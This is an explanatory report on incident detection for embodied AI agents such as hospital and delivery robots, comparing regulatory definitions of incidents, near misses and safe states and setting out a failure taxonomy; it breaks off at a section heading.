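# Incident detection requirements for AI agents that act in the physical world

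## Agents in the physical world and the purpose of incident detection

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses a physical environment and acts on it through a machine such as a robot, a driverless vehicle or a drone. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place these systems at the overlap between classical industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents such as virtual assistants, which have some autonomy but no body. An embodied agent has both a body and some autonomy, so its mistakes can bruise, cut or crush someone directly.

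Incident detection is the part of a safety protocol that deals with such mistakes once they are under way. An incident is an event that a protocol requires to be noticed and responded to, and protocols differ on which events count. A detection requirement specifies the event, the signal used to detect it, how quickly and reliably it should be detected, and the response. These requirements exist because a machine can hurt someone and continue its task without anyone knowing, including the company that runs it.

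A hypothetical robot delivers supplies in a hospital. It has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, several cameras and a microphone. A nurse asks it to bring two bags of saline to room 12, and it fetches them from the store, rides the lift and sets them down by the bed. A supervisor in an office elsewhere oversees forty of these robots and sees a robot's camera images only when that robot sends an alarm or a request for help.

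Diligent Robotics has placed its Moxi robot, a wheeled base with an arm, in more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). The company's chief executive describes hospital hallways as tight spaces full of fast-moving people, doors and carts. All of Moxi's safety functions run on the robot itself, so they keep working when the Wi-Fi drops. Children's Hospital Los Angeles reports more than 40,000 deliveries. At that volume, a mishap that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries would already have happened about four times there.

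### How the robot senses, plans and acts

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of physical AI, divide the work of nearly all such machines into four layers: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and the task, planning, and turning the plan into movement. In conventional robot control, engineers build these layers as separate programs. One turns camera images into a list of objects and positions, another computes a route around them, and a third drives the motors. This separation makes mishaps easier to investigate. If the hospital robot bumps a trolley, an engineer can check whether the trolley was on the list.

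A learned policy replaces some or all of those programs with a neural network. In robotics, a "policy" is whatever maps inputs (sensor data, the robot's state, its instructions) to actions, as Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains. Engineers typically train the network on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks, and it learns to imitate them.

The most widely discussed form today is the vision-language-action model. *MANGO* (2026) describes the model as receiving three inputs at each step: images from the robot's cameras, an instruction in ordinary language, and the robot's proprioceptive state, meaning the measured positions of its joints. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an experimental study on an industrial arm, a vision encoder extracts features from the images, a backbone that usually comes from a large language model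 combines them with the words, and a decoder turns the result into motor commands. These parts are trained together, so there may be no list of objects for an engineer to check afterwards.

The model usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes a cycle in which the policy predicts a sequence, the robot carries out the first part of it, and the policy then predicts a new sequence from a new observation. The policy receives no new information between observations. If a patient reaches across the bed during that time, the arm continues its planned movement unless another component intervenes.

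A learned policy lets the hospital robot act on a loosely worded request and handle packaging that nobody programmed it for. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model of this type, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, it controlled a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate, according to *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That rate is impressive for a robot in a real factory, but it still means that about one attempt in 25 failed. Hospital robots are also moving toward this type of model. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Diligent is developing a single learned model for both navigation and manipulation.

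The drawback is that failures become harder to foresee. Agia notes that these policies remain sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the phrasing of instructions, and may fail abruptly and without clear warning. For example, a new brand of saline bag with shinier plastic might be enough to cause a failure.

This complicates the idea of an operating domain, the places, conditions and tasks for which the agent's makers designed it. Vehicle rules use the term "operational design domain". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among its possible limits. The hospital robot's domain might be wards and corridors with dry floors, loads under five kilograms, and no operating theatres. A designer can write these limits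 down, and a program can check most of them. But a learned policy also has a second boundary, where its training examples become sparse, and no one has mapped it. The robot can therefore be well within its written domain when it meets a situation that its training didn't cover.

A runtime monitor checks the agent for signs of failure or danger while it operates and flags them. It can be as simple as a limit on motor current or as complex as a second neural network. Because it works from outside the policy, engineers can use it even when they cannot interpret the policy's inner workings. A safe state is a condition in which the agent poses little further risk. For a road vehicle, the European Commission's text calls this a minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. For the hospital robot, it would probably mean brakes on, arm folded and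 load set down.

### From the event to the remedy

Suppose the robot backs out of room 12 and the elbow of its arm catches a drip line, pulling the needle out of a patient's hand. A full remedy needs a chain of steps:

1. The event happens.
2. A sensor registers it. Here, a torque sensor in the arm reads a brief sideways pull.
3. Software or a person classifies it, which means recognising the pull as a snagged line and not as a brush against a curtain.
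4. The agent responds by stopping and letting the line go slack.
5. The robot saves the data from the seconds before and after.
6. Someone hears about it: a nurse at once, and later whoever can change the robot.

Any step after the event can fail even when the others work. The tube may be so thin and soft that the pull is lost in the sensor's ordinary noise, which leaves even a good classifier without a usable signal. Or the sensor may measure the pull correctly, but the software classifies it as normal contact. That mistake is easier to make with an arm than with a car. As Alt and colleagues point out, safety for autonomous vehicles centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact, so contact alone cannot indicate an incident.

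The response can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. The robot may freeze as programmed while the line is still taut around its elbow, which does not help the patient. It may back away correctly but record over its video an hour later, leaving engineers with only a nurse's recollection to explain why the arm was sticking out. Or it may back away and keep the video but send the alert to the supply department, which has closed for the day.

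If the five steps after the event each work 95 times in 100, and their failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 77 times in 100. A manufacturer's report that its sensor is excellent covers only one of those steps.

On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. ERR News' follow-up report, *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, gives the company's account. It says the robot contacted Starship's back office, where staff were responsible for moving it off the road, and that it waited at the kerb and stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. Pepe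 Aaviksoo, the company's head of operations, said the situation looked clear from their side because the bus had driven off and they saw no police or rescue vehicles.

On that account, the operator knew about the collision but missed the harm, which was inside the bus. Starship's office was reassured when the bus drove away, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. The driver had asked whether anyone needed an ambulance. When nobody said they did, including the passengers who had just fallen over, the driver and the bus company's control centre agreed to carry on through the rush hour. A passenger complained about their health later. In Estonia, the operator of a delivery robot must notify the emergency centre of an injury if the operator is able to recognise it, for example through a camera. An operator who does not see the injury may therefore have no duty to report it.

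According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship blamed the misread signal on darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents.

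People can also make the mistakes that lead to an incident. When a robot from the delivery company Coco crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, a spokesperson said it "was not a sensor malfunction". GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that the company then told its remote operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the view seems.

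Saved data do little for the patient who lost the drip line but help later patients, so operators can easily neglect them and regulators have reason to require them. New draft UN rules for automated driving call for an on-board data storage system, continuous monitoring of performance, and reporting after deployment (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

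### Prevention and detection

Prevention stops an act before the machine carries it out. The hospital robot might refuse a load above its limit, slow down near beds, or keep its arm folded whenever its wheels turn. Detection means noticing when something goes wrong anyway. A protocol needs both. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, guardrails can filter out hazardous commands that designers foresaw, but a changing environment will still produce failures during execution. A command filter would not have protected the drip line, because "leave the room" is a harmless command.

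Detection and prevention are hard to separate in practice. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with two parts. One detects from the camera image whether the robot is failing now, and the other predicts the scene after the policy's proposed action and estimates the risk of failure there. Agia likewise defines failure detection as judging, from what has happened so far, whether the policy will fail if it continues. If a monitor flags a crooked grip on a glass vial two seconds before the vial would fall, it has detected a bad grasp and prevented a breakage. Whether a protocol counts this as detection or prevention depends on whether its requirement names the bad grasp or the breakage.

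### Missed incidents, false alarms and delay

A missed incident is one that the detector did not flag, and a false alarm is a flag raised when no incident occurred. Reducing one usually increases the other. If the engineers make the arm's torque monitor more sensitive, it will catch more snagged lines but also halt the robot more often for curtains. False alarms can also lead people to ignore real incidents. A supervisor with forty robots who has dismissed thirty curtain alarms that morning is likely to dismiss an alarm for a snagged drip line too.

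False alarms are also much easier to count than missed incidents, because each one leaves a record in the detector's log. Someone has to learn of a missed incident from another source. When ERR News inquired following the Tallinn crash, Estonia's Transport Administration had registered no traffic accidents with human casualties involving delivery robots. Its head of road safety, Maria Pashkevich, said some might have happened without being reported to the police.

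Detection delay is the time between the start of an incident and the flag. It should be reported separately because a detector can do well on the other two measures and still be too slow. Agia's experiments count a warning at any point in a failed run as a correct detection, so Agia reports the time of the first warning separately. A flag in the last second of a failed delivery counts as a success on the first measure but may come too late to be useful.

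The delay a protocol can tolerate depends on the failure. Agia separates erratic behaviour, where the policy's successive plans contradict each other and the arm may hit something, from stalled progress, where the robot stands still or drifts off its task. Erratic behaviour needs fast detection, while a stall does not require immediate intervention. At one metre per second, a slow walk, the hospital robot covers ten centimetres in a tenth of a second and three metres in three seconds. A monitor that needs three seconds to interpret a video clip can reasonably be used to detect that the robot is lost, but it is too slow to stop the robot from running over someone's foot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that the time taken to compute a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. The survey cites one monitor that signals in under 100 milliseconds by comparing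 the movements of the robot and the objects around it with those in successful demonstrations.

Delay matters more for agents that act in the physical world than for most software because the harm is often irreversible. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recover a spilled dose of a scarce drug or undo a broken hip. Alt and colleagues add that correcting a whole fleet is slow, since shutting down or reconfiguring robots may mean sending people to many separate warehouses, hospitals and homes.

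Stopping at the first sign of trouble is probably right for a slow wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but elsewhere a stop can itself be a hazard. The hospital robot might halt across the doors of a lift that a resuscitation team needs, or while its arm is holding a patient's sleeve. Cutting the power is worse still for a machine that has to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* contrasts a fixed arm, which usually becomes safe when the power is cut, with a 150-pound humanoid, which falls over and may do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. The safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance is still a committee draft at ISO, the international standards body.

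Vehicle rules also leave a gap in what must be reported. *ADS* (2026), an April proposal by the engineering society SAE to revise the draft UN text, notes that the draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle's failure to reach its safe state when one was necessary, but not a vehicle that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft did not define an unsafe place. Under a similar rule, a hospital robot that entered its safe state while blocking a fire door would count as having responded correctly, and no one would have to report it.

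## What counts as an incident

A protocol's definition of an incident determines what someone has to detect, and the main rule-makers define the term differently. For example, if a robot parks across a fire door but causes no damage or injury, someone would have to detect it under some of these definitions but not others.

### Hazard, fault, failure, near miss, incident and accident

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. A wet corridor is a hazard to the hospital robot, and the robot's arm is a hazard to patients if it is left sticking out at face height.

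The terms "fault" and "failure" describe the machine. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles define a fault as "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure", in hardware or software. A failure occurs when the fault makes a component or system stop behaving as intended. A crack in the cable to the robot's wrist camera is a fault, and it may cause no trouble for months. When the cable breaks and the picture freezes, the camera has failed. If the arm is moving towards a bed at that moment, the failure has also created a hazard.

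A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a robot arm swinging just past a nurse's head. "Accident" usually means an event that did cause harm, often serious harm. EU aviation law reserves the term for deaths, serious injuries, major damage to an aircraft and missing aircraft.

Definitions of "incident" differ. In aviation, it means an event other than an accident that affects or could affect safety, which includes a near miss but not a broken wrist. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, counts the broken wrist as an incident but not the near miss. Two safety teams using these different definitions could therefore each report three incidents in a year without having any type of event in common.

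An event can also count as an incident when no part has failed. The Commission's rules use the term "operational safety" for hazards that arise while every part is working, such as when the system misses an object, fog sets in, or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. According to Starship, the delivery robot in the Tallinn collision misread a traffic signal and had no broken parts.

Learned policies make this more common. A policy that grips an unfamiliar saline bag badly is doing what its training produced, and engineers could disagree about whether that is a fault. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group on automated driving that investigators similarly struggle to find the root cause of an accident when a single AI model does all the driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A protocol that defines incidents by faults would miss many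 such events, so most rules define them by what happened.

### Drawing the line at harm

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an "AI hazard" is the same except that the event "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. This is broader than an engineer's definition of a hazard because it covers events as well as conditions, so it includes a robot arm sweeping past a nurse's ear.

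The EU's AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets a higher bar. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
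- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition has no counterpart to the OECD's "AI hazard". If a robot's elbow pulls a drip needle out of a patient's hand, the OECD's definition of an incident covers the event, but the AI Act's probably doesn't unless the patient was depending on the drip.

Harm is a poor basis for a detector, although it is what people ultimately care about and a doctor can confirm it. A bruise may appear the next day, and the robot has no sensor for it. In Tallinn, the injuries were inside the bus, out of sight. The words "directly or indirectly" make detection even harder. If the robot brings a drug an hour late and the patient gets worse, that may well be an incident, but only someone reading the medical notes could find it.

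### Drawing the line at physical impact

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. It defines a crash by an event that is relatively easy to observe, "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death.

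A company's vehicle is also involved in a crash, even if it touches nothing, when its steering, braking or acceleration contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the van behind swerves into a parked car, that is a crash for the robotaxi's operator to consider. The robotaxi's motion data would show only a sharp stop, so a detector triggered only by impacts would miss it. The automated system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the event is still in scope if a human takes control at the last moment.

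The company must report a crash only if it also meets further criteria. For automated driving, a crash qualifies if it involves a death, someone's transport to hospital for treatment, a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or property damage likely to exceed $1,000. A crash with less damage still qualifies if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The criteria mainly exclude minor collisions in which another driver hits a robotaxi.

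NHTSA defines "notice" of a crash broadly. It covers information from any source, including media reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. Poor sensors therefore don't excuse a company from reporting a crash that a newspaper covers. But if a company's own systems miss a crash and no one tells the company about it, it has nothing to report, so the definition gives companies little incentive to improve their detection.

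A definition based on impact also leaves out harm that occurs without contact. If the Tallinn bus had stopped a metre short of the robot, the standing passengers might still have fallen and been hurt. This probably would not have counted as a crash under NHTSA's definition, because no vehicle would have hit another road user or any property.

### Drawing the line at endangerment

Aviation rules cover events that create danger as well as those that cause damage. EU Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". A "serious incident" is a narrower category, for events whose circumstances indicate that an accident was highly probable.

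The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) lists typical examples of serious incidents, including fires that the crew put out, take-offs from a closed runway, and the failure of more than one of the required back-up systems for guidance and navigation. It also lists near collisions that required an avoidance manoeuvre, "or when an avoidance action would have been appropriate". Applied to robots, that last phrase would cover an arm that misses a patient only because the patient happened to lean back, even though the robot took no avoiding action.

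The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) gives a much longer list, which applies to remotely piloted aircraft as well as those with a crew on board. Many entries require judgement, such as a misread display, which is reportable if it "has or could have endangered the aircraft, its occupants or any other person". Other events are reportable whenever they occur, including a rejected take-off, a hard landing, a precautionary or forced landing, the loss of a back-up system, and the activation of a stall warning or another automatic protection.

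Entries that require no judgement are more useful for machines. A program can easily log that the arm's protective stop fired or that the gripper lost its load, but no sensor measures whether a person "could have" come to harm. Several of these entries also describe a safety system working as intended. For example, a stall warning is reportable even when it saves the aircraft, because the aircraft shouldn't have been close to a stall.

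Near collisions are harder to define. When air traffic rules set a minimum separation, any breach of it is an occurrence, and a computer can check the distances. Otherwise, under the European Commission's list, a near collision counts if people perceived the aircraft to pass too close. Most hospital wards similarly have no set minimum distance between a moving robot arm and a nurse leaning over the same bed.

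### Drawing the line at loss of ability

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving adds a test of whether the machine could still do its job, or at least get itself to safety. Annex 3 includes "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary", where ADS means automated driving system and a mitigated risk condition is a safe state. The entry leaves out stops in unsafe places and, as SAE also pointed out, conflicts on the way to the safe state. A car that cuts across two lanes and makes other drivers brake, then stops safely on the hard shoulder, has not failed under this entry.

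Lists of this sort matter a lot in the new rules. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN discussions, reports the co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. If approval depends less on prior tests, it matters more what manufacturers notice once the vehicles are in use.

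The EU already has a list built on the same idea. Its entry on safe states is almost identical to the UN one, apart from the older term "minimal risk condition". The European Commission groups the reportable occurrences as follows:

- **Driving:** safety-critical occurrences known to the manufacturer; operation outside the design domain; failure to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary; communication problems, where safety depends on a connection; cybersecurity problems; and contact with a remote operator over major failures.
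- **Users:** errors, misuse and the prevention of misuse.
- **Technical condition:** failures that make the system ask an operator to intervene; maintenance and repair problems; and unauthorised modifications.
- **New scenarios:** newly identified situations that matter for safety.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules for automated parking and several definitions but did not change this list.

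The most serious category in the EU text, a "critical occurrence", requires a collision while the automated system is engaged. As a result, someone must need medical assistance, an air bag must deploy, or damage to a vehicle or stationary object must exceed "a certain threshold", which the definition doesn't specify. Everything else that affects safety is a "non-critical occurrence", including an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The list of what to report has no separate entry for near misses, but it introduces the driving entries with "such as", so near misses could still be covered.

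The global technical regulation that the UN drafted alongside Regulation No. 185 has slightly more specific thresholds for "significant" and "critical" occurrences. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry trade group, the thresholds depend on whether an injury needs medical attention and whether a vehicle needs a tow.

An agent can also lose ability gradually. Delegates working on official guidance to the UN rules have discussed when a performance problem amounts to an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, which would include degradations that affect an automated driving system's ability to drive within its declared domain and go beyond expected variability. A hospital robot whose grip slips slightly more often each month might similarly qualify, even if no single slip stands out and it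 has not yet dropped anything important.

An event can count as an incident even if the machine is not at fault. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure reporting template* lists nine causes for such a failure, including software, hardware, weather, construction, loss of communication and the actions of other road users.

### Five hard cases

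None of these rules was written for a hospital robot, and NHTSA's order covers only motor vehicles built mainly for public roads. Their wording can still be applied to other machines to see which events would count as incidents. Four of the cases are hypothetical: a robot stops safely but blocks a fire exit; a person walks into a stationary robot, with no injury or damage; a robot arm finishes its task after nearly striking someone; and a drone loses its control link and lands as designed.

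On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

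| Case | Harm (OECD incident, AI Act serious incident) | Impact (NHTSA crash) | Endangerment (aviation occurrence) | Loss of ability (UN item on safe states) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot blocks a fire exit | No, but an OECD hazard | No | Yes, if people might need the exit | No: it reached its safe state |
| Person bumps a stationary robot | No | No, unless someone alleges injury or damage | Probably not | No |
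| Arm nearly strikes someone | No, but an OECD hazard | No | Yes, and possibly a serious incident | No: it never lost the ability to work |
| Drone loses its link and lands | No; an OECD hazard if people were below | No | Yes, as a precautionary landing | No: it reached its safe state |
| Waymo cars enter a closure | No reported harm, but an OECD hazard | No reported impact | Yes | Only if the cars needed to stop and failed to |

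The cases are deliberately awkward and none involves reported harm, so the empty columns don't show that harm and impact are bad definitions. Both would cover more cases in a set of ordinary collisions. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car and does $200 of damage, NHTSA's wording covers the collision, but the AI Act's would not.

The table shows how much the classification depends on details of wording, most clearly in the case of the drone. Under the UN item, the lost link is not an incident because the drone responded as it should. Under the EU's wider list, it is a communication-related occurrence, provided the drone's safety depends on the link. Both answers are reasonable, since the landing was safe but an operator whose drones lose their links every week still needs to know.

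A person walking into a stationary robot is the one case that most definitions exclude, probably rightly. But whether it should count depends on where the robot stopped. If the robot stopped just behind a blind corner, the collision would be evidence that it chooses bad places to stop.

Aviation offers a close parallel to the Waymo case. Its list includes any "actual or potential taxiway or runway incursion", meaning an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway or taxiway where it shouldn't be, whether or not another aircraft was near. A closed stretch of freeway is similar, because it is closed to let people work there without traffic. It is less certain that the UN item applies. It does if the cars recognised the closure and couldn't reach a safe state. If they never recognised the closure, they may not have registered any need to stop, and whether the item applies depends on whether "when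 necessary" means necessary in fact or in the system's own assessment.

California acted on the episode although it involved no reported crash, and crash counts alone would have given the state little reason to act. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune also reported, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The closure can matter even if that figure is right. NHTSA likewise states in its order that it will also consider information about non-crash incidents and may open defect investigations.

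### Why count events that hurt nobody

The argument for a broad definition has three premises:

1. Near misses are more frequent than accidents.
2. They share causes with accidents.
3. An operator that notices them can act on those causes before an accident happens.

The conclusion is that protocols should count near misses as incidents.

The statement about frequency is the easiest to defend, though no fixed ratio holds. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. A European Commission presentation of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used a large dataset of recorded everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, or fewer than four near-crashes per crash. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since counting every hard brake as a near-crash would produce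 a much higher ratio.

When serious events are rare, even a modest ratio of near misses to injuries makes a change in risk easier to detect. Suppose a hospital's robots have made 40,000 deliveries without injuring anyone. By a standard statistical rule, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000, at 95% confidence. Now suppose the true rates are one injury per 100,000 deliveries and one near miss per 2,000, and a software update doubles both. Over the next 40,000 deliveries, the hospital should expect about 40 near misses, up from 20, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Expected injuries would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but the hospital would still have a 45% chance of recording none.

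The main dispute is whether near misses and accidents share causes. If they don't, those 20 extra near misses may be unrelated to the next injury.

There is decent evidence that near misses often have the same causes as accidents. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) compared British railway events that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in a near miss. Only 3 of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that car crashes and near-crashes arise in different ways, but it also found that estimates based on near-crashes tend to understate how dangerous a risk factor is.

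The strongest counterexample is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005. The Baker panel, which reviewed the company's US refineries afterwards, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Slips, falls and cut hands had become rarer, but they had little to do with the overfilled tower that caused the explosion.

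These findings are compatible because near misses are informative mainly about accidents of the same type. An arm passing too close to a nurse is evidence about the risk of arms striking nurses, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of a battery fire. Adding up all of a robot's minor mishaps into one number, as the popular version of Heinrich's ratio encourages, would repeat BP's mistake. A hospital could halve its count by teaching the robot to stop dropping towels, without reducing the risk of a battery fire or an injured nurse.

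In a near miss, something prevented the accident, such as a nurse stepping back or a protective stop working. Causes that also disable this last defence tend to produce accidents instead, so a collection of near misses will contain too few of them. For example, a frozen camera makes a robot arm more likely to hit someone and also prevents the robot from recording how close it came. This may partly explain why near-crashes understate risk.

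The Commission's presentation also reports how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that when one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the gap is smaller in the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision, roughly the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832. The results support using small gaps as a warning sign, but they don't settle the dispute about causes because the test didn't compare crashes with near misses.

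Acting early on a near miss depends on the organisation as much as on the machine. Someone has to detect the near miss, work out why it happened and have the authority to change something. If a robot arm nearly strikes a nurse but finishes its task, the log entry reads "task complete". The organisation won't learn of the near miss unless a monitor was measuring distances or the nurse complains.

So the argument mostly holds, though its supporters sometimes conclude too much from it. It justifies counting near misses that resemble a specific accident worth preventing, but not treating the total number of near misses as a measure of safety.

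### The case for a narrow definition

Someone has to review every event that counts as an incident, so a definition that captures ten thousand events a year creates far more work than one that captures ten. Proposed guidance for the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under May 2026, would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence systematically, even though many analyses will lead to no corrective action.

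The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the incident criteria in the UN's global text. It argues that a threshold of "medical attention" could cover a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that using ambulance detection as a trigger could produce false positives. It also argues that a tow-away may be a poor sign of severity, because minor sensor damage can leave a modern automated vehicle undrivable after an otherwise trivial collision.

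The objection about bandages is a good one. The Alliance proposes adopting NHTSA's thresholds, which would work for injuries because NHTSA requires transport to a hospital. Adopting them would change little for tow-aways, because NHTSA also counts tow-aways for the automated vehicles the Alliance has in mind. The Alliance also argues that companies already have the systems to report this way, which is a more convincing reason to copy NHTSA.

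NHTSA has moved towards a narrower approach. It says the latest changes to its order reduce the burden on companies and have "sharpened the focus on safety critical information".

Trivial alarms and reports also make serious events hard to spot. The supervisor dismissing curtain alarms could miss one as it happens, and a regulator with thousands of trivial reports could miss one in the archive, because a serious event looks much like the rest until someone examines it.

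Broad counts are also hard to compare. NHTSA applies stricter reporting criteria to automated driving than to driver assistance. If a robotaxi and a car with lane-keeping each suffer $2,000 of damage in a collision with no other consequences, only the robotaxi's collision is reportable, so raw totals would make the robotaxi look worse. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that early automated vehicles' event rates can't be compared directly with those of conventional vehicles, because the automated ones cover far fewer miles and operate in particular places. TRL proposes splitting the data by the conditions known to affect risk.

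Counting near misses makes operators harder to compare, because the count depends on how well each operator detects them. A hospital that fits its robots with better distance sensors will record more near misses the following month, even if the robots move exactly as before. If regulators or customers rank operators by near misses, an operator can cheaply improve its ranking by buying worse sensors, whereas a count of deaths is much harder to manipulate.

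These objections are strong against reporting every event to a regulator, but weaker against detecting every event. A robot can save ten seconds of data whenever its arm passes close to a person at speed, and engineers can review the recordings in batches without reporting them to a regulator. The EU's vehicle rules separate detection from reporting to some extent. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of critical occurrences without delay, but many lesser ones appear only in a yearly report, as rates per hour or per kilometre.

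A graded scale defines incidents better than a single threshold. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* proposes seven categories for road vehicles: collision, near-collision, safety-critical event, proximity conflict, non-conflict critical incident, safety-relevant violation and road rule violation. It divides collisions into five levels, from gentle contact that nobody reports to the police up to serious injury or death. On a scale like this, what the Waymo cars did would count as a violation or critical incident even though they hit nothing. An operator could decide separately for each category whether to stop the machine, save the data or call someone.

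A hospital would need different categories, because its robots are supposed to touch things. It might record every protective stop, dropped load and unplanned contact with a person, review the close passes each week, and call a nurse whenever a line or tube pulls tight. Sensors can register most of these events. A robot blocking a fire door would be harder to detect, because its motors, brakes and joints would all give normal readings. The robot would need the locations of the fire doors to flag the problem.

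## The failures that protocols are meant to catch

A detector that looks for broken parts will miss a robot that has parked across a fire door. Each type of detector suits certain kinds of failure, so it helps to sort failures by how they arise as well as by the harm they do. No single standard does this for all embodied agents. A workable classification has ten categories, which overlap:

1. unwanted contact, falls and loss of stability
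2. hardware and software faults
3. errors of perception or judgement with no broken part
4. operation outside the intended domain
5. task failure, such as a dropped object or endless repetition
6. actions that the agent carries out correctly but that are dangerous in context
7. failure to reach a safe state, or a stop that obstructs others
8. loss of communication or of remote supervision
9. tampering and hostile instructions
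10. slow degradation, and one fault repeated across a fleet

### Contact, falls and broken parts

Unwanted contact happens when a machine touches something unplanned or pushes harder than planned. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) describes moving robots striking or trapping workers after a sudden start, a change of speed or a movement outside the programmed path. It lists causes including badly marked robot zones, sensor errors and software errors. The usual signal is a jump in joint torque or motor current. Soft, slow contact is harder to spot. A wheel squeezing a drip tube against the floor, for example, puts almost no extra load on its motor.

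A machine becomes unstable when its weight moves beyond its base of support. A tilt sensor registers this quickly, but often too late to prevent the fall. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI coding agents simulated robots, which the agents could steer directly or control by writing programs. One task was to put three batteries into a bin. The top three agents each put the first battery in the bin, but their robots fell over before reaching the next one. A monitor that checked only whether the battery was in the bin would have recorded good progress until the fall.

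Hardware and software faults include cracked cables and crashed programs. To find them, engineers look for readings outside the physically possible range, disagreement between duplicate sensors, or a missing heartbeat, the regular message a component sends to show that it is still running. These checks can miss intermittent faults. They can also miss a frozen camera if its last image shows an empty corridor and the corridor is usually empty.

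Detectors for these two categories are mature because engineers can define normal behaviour in advance and measure departures from it with simple instruments. A torque limit works even if the robot cannot identify what its arm has hit. The measurement also doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the policy's mistakes don't corrupt it.

### Errors with no broken part

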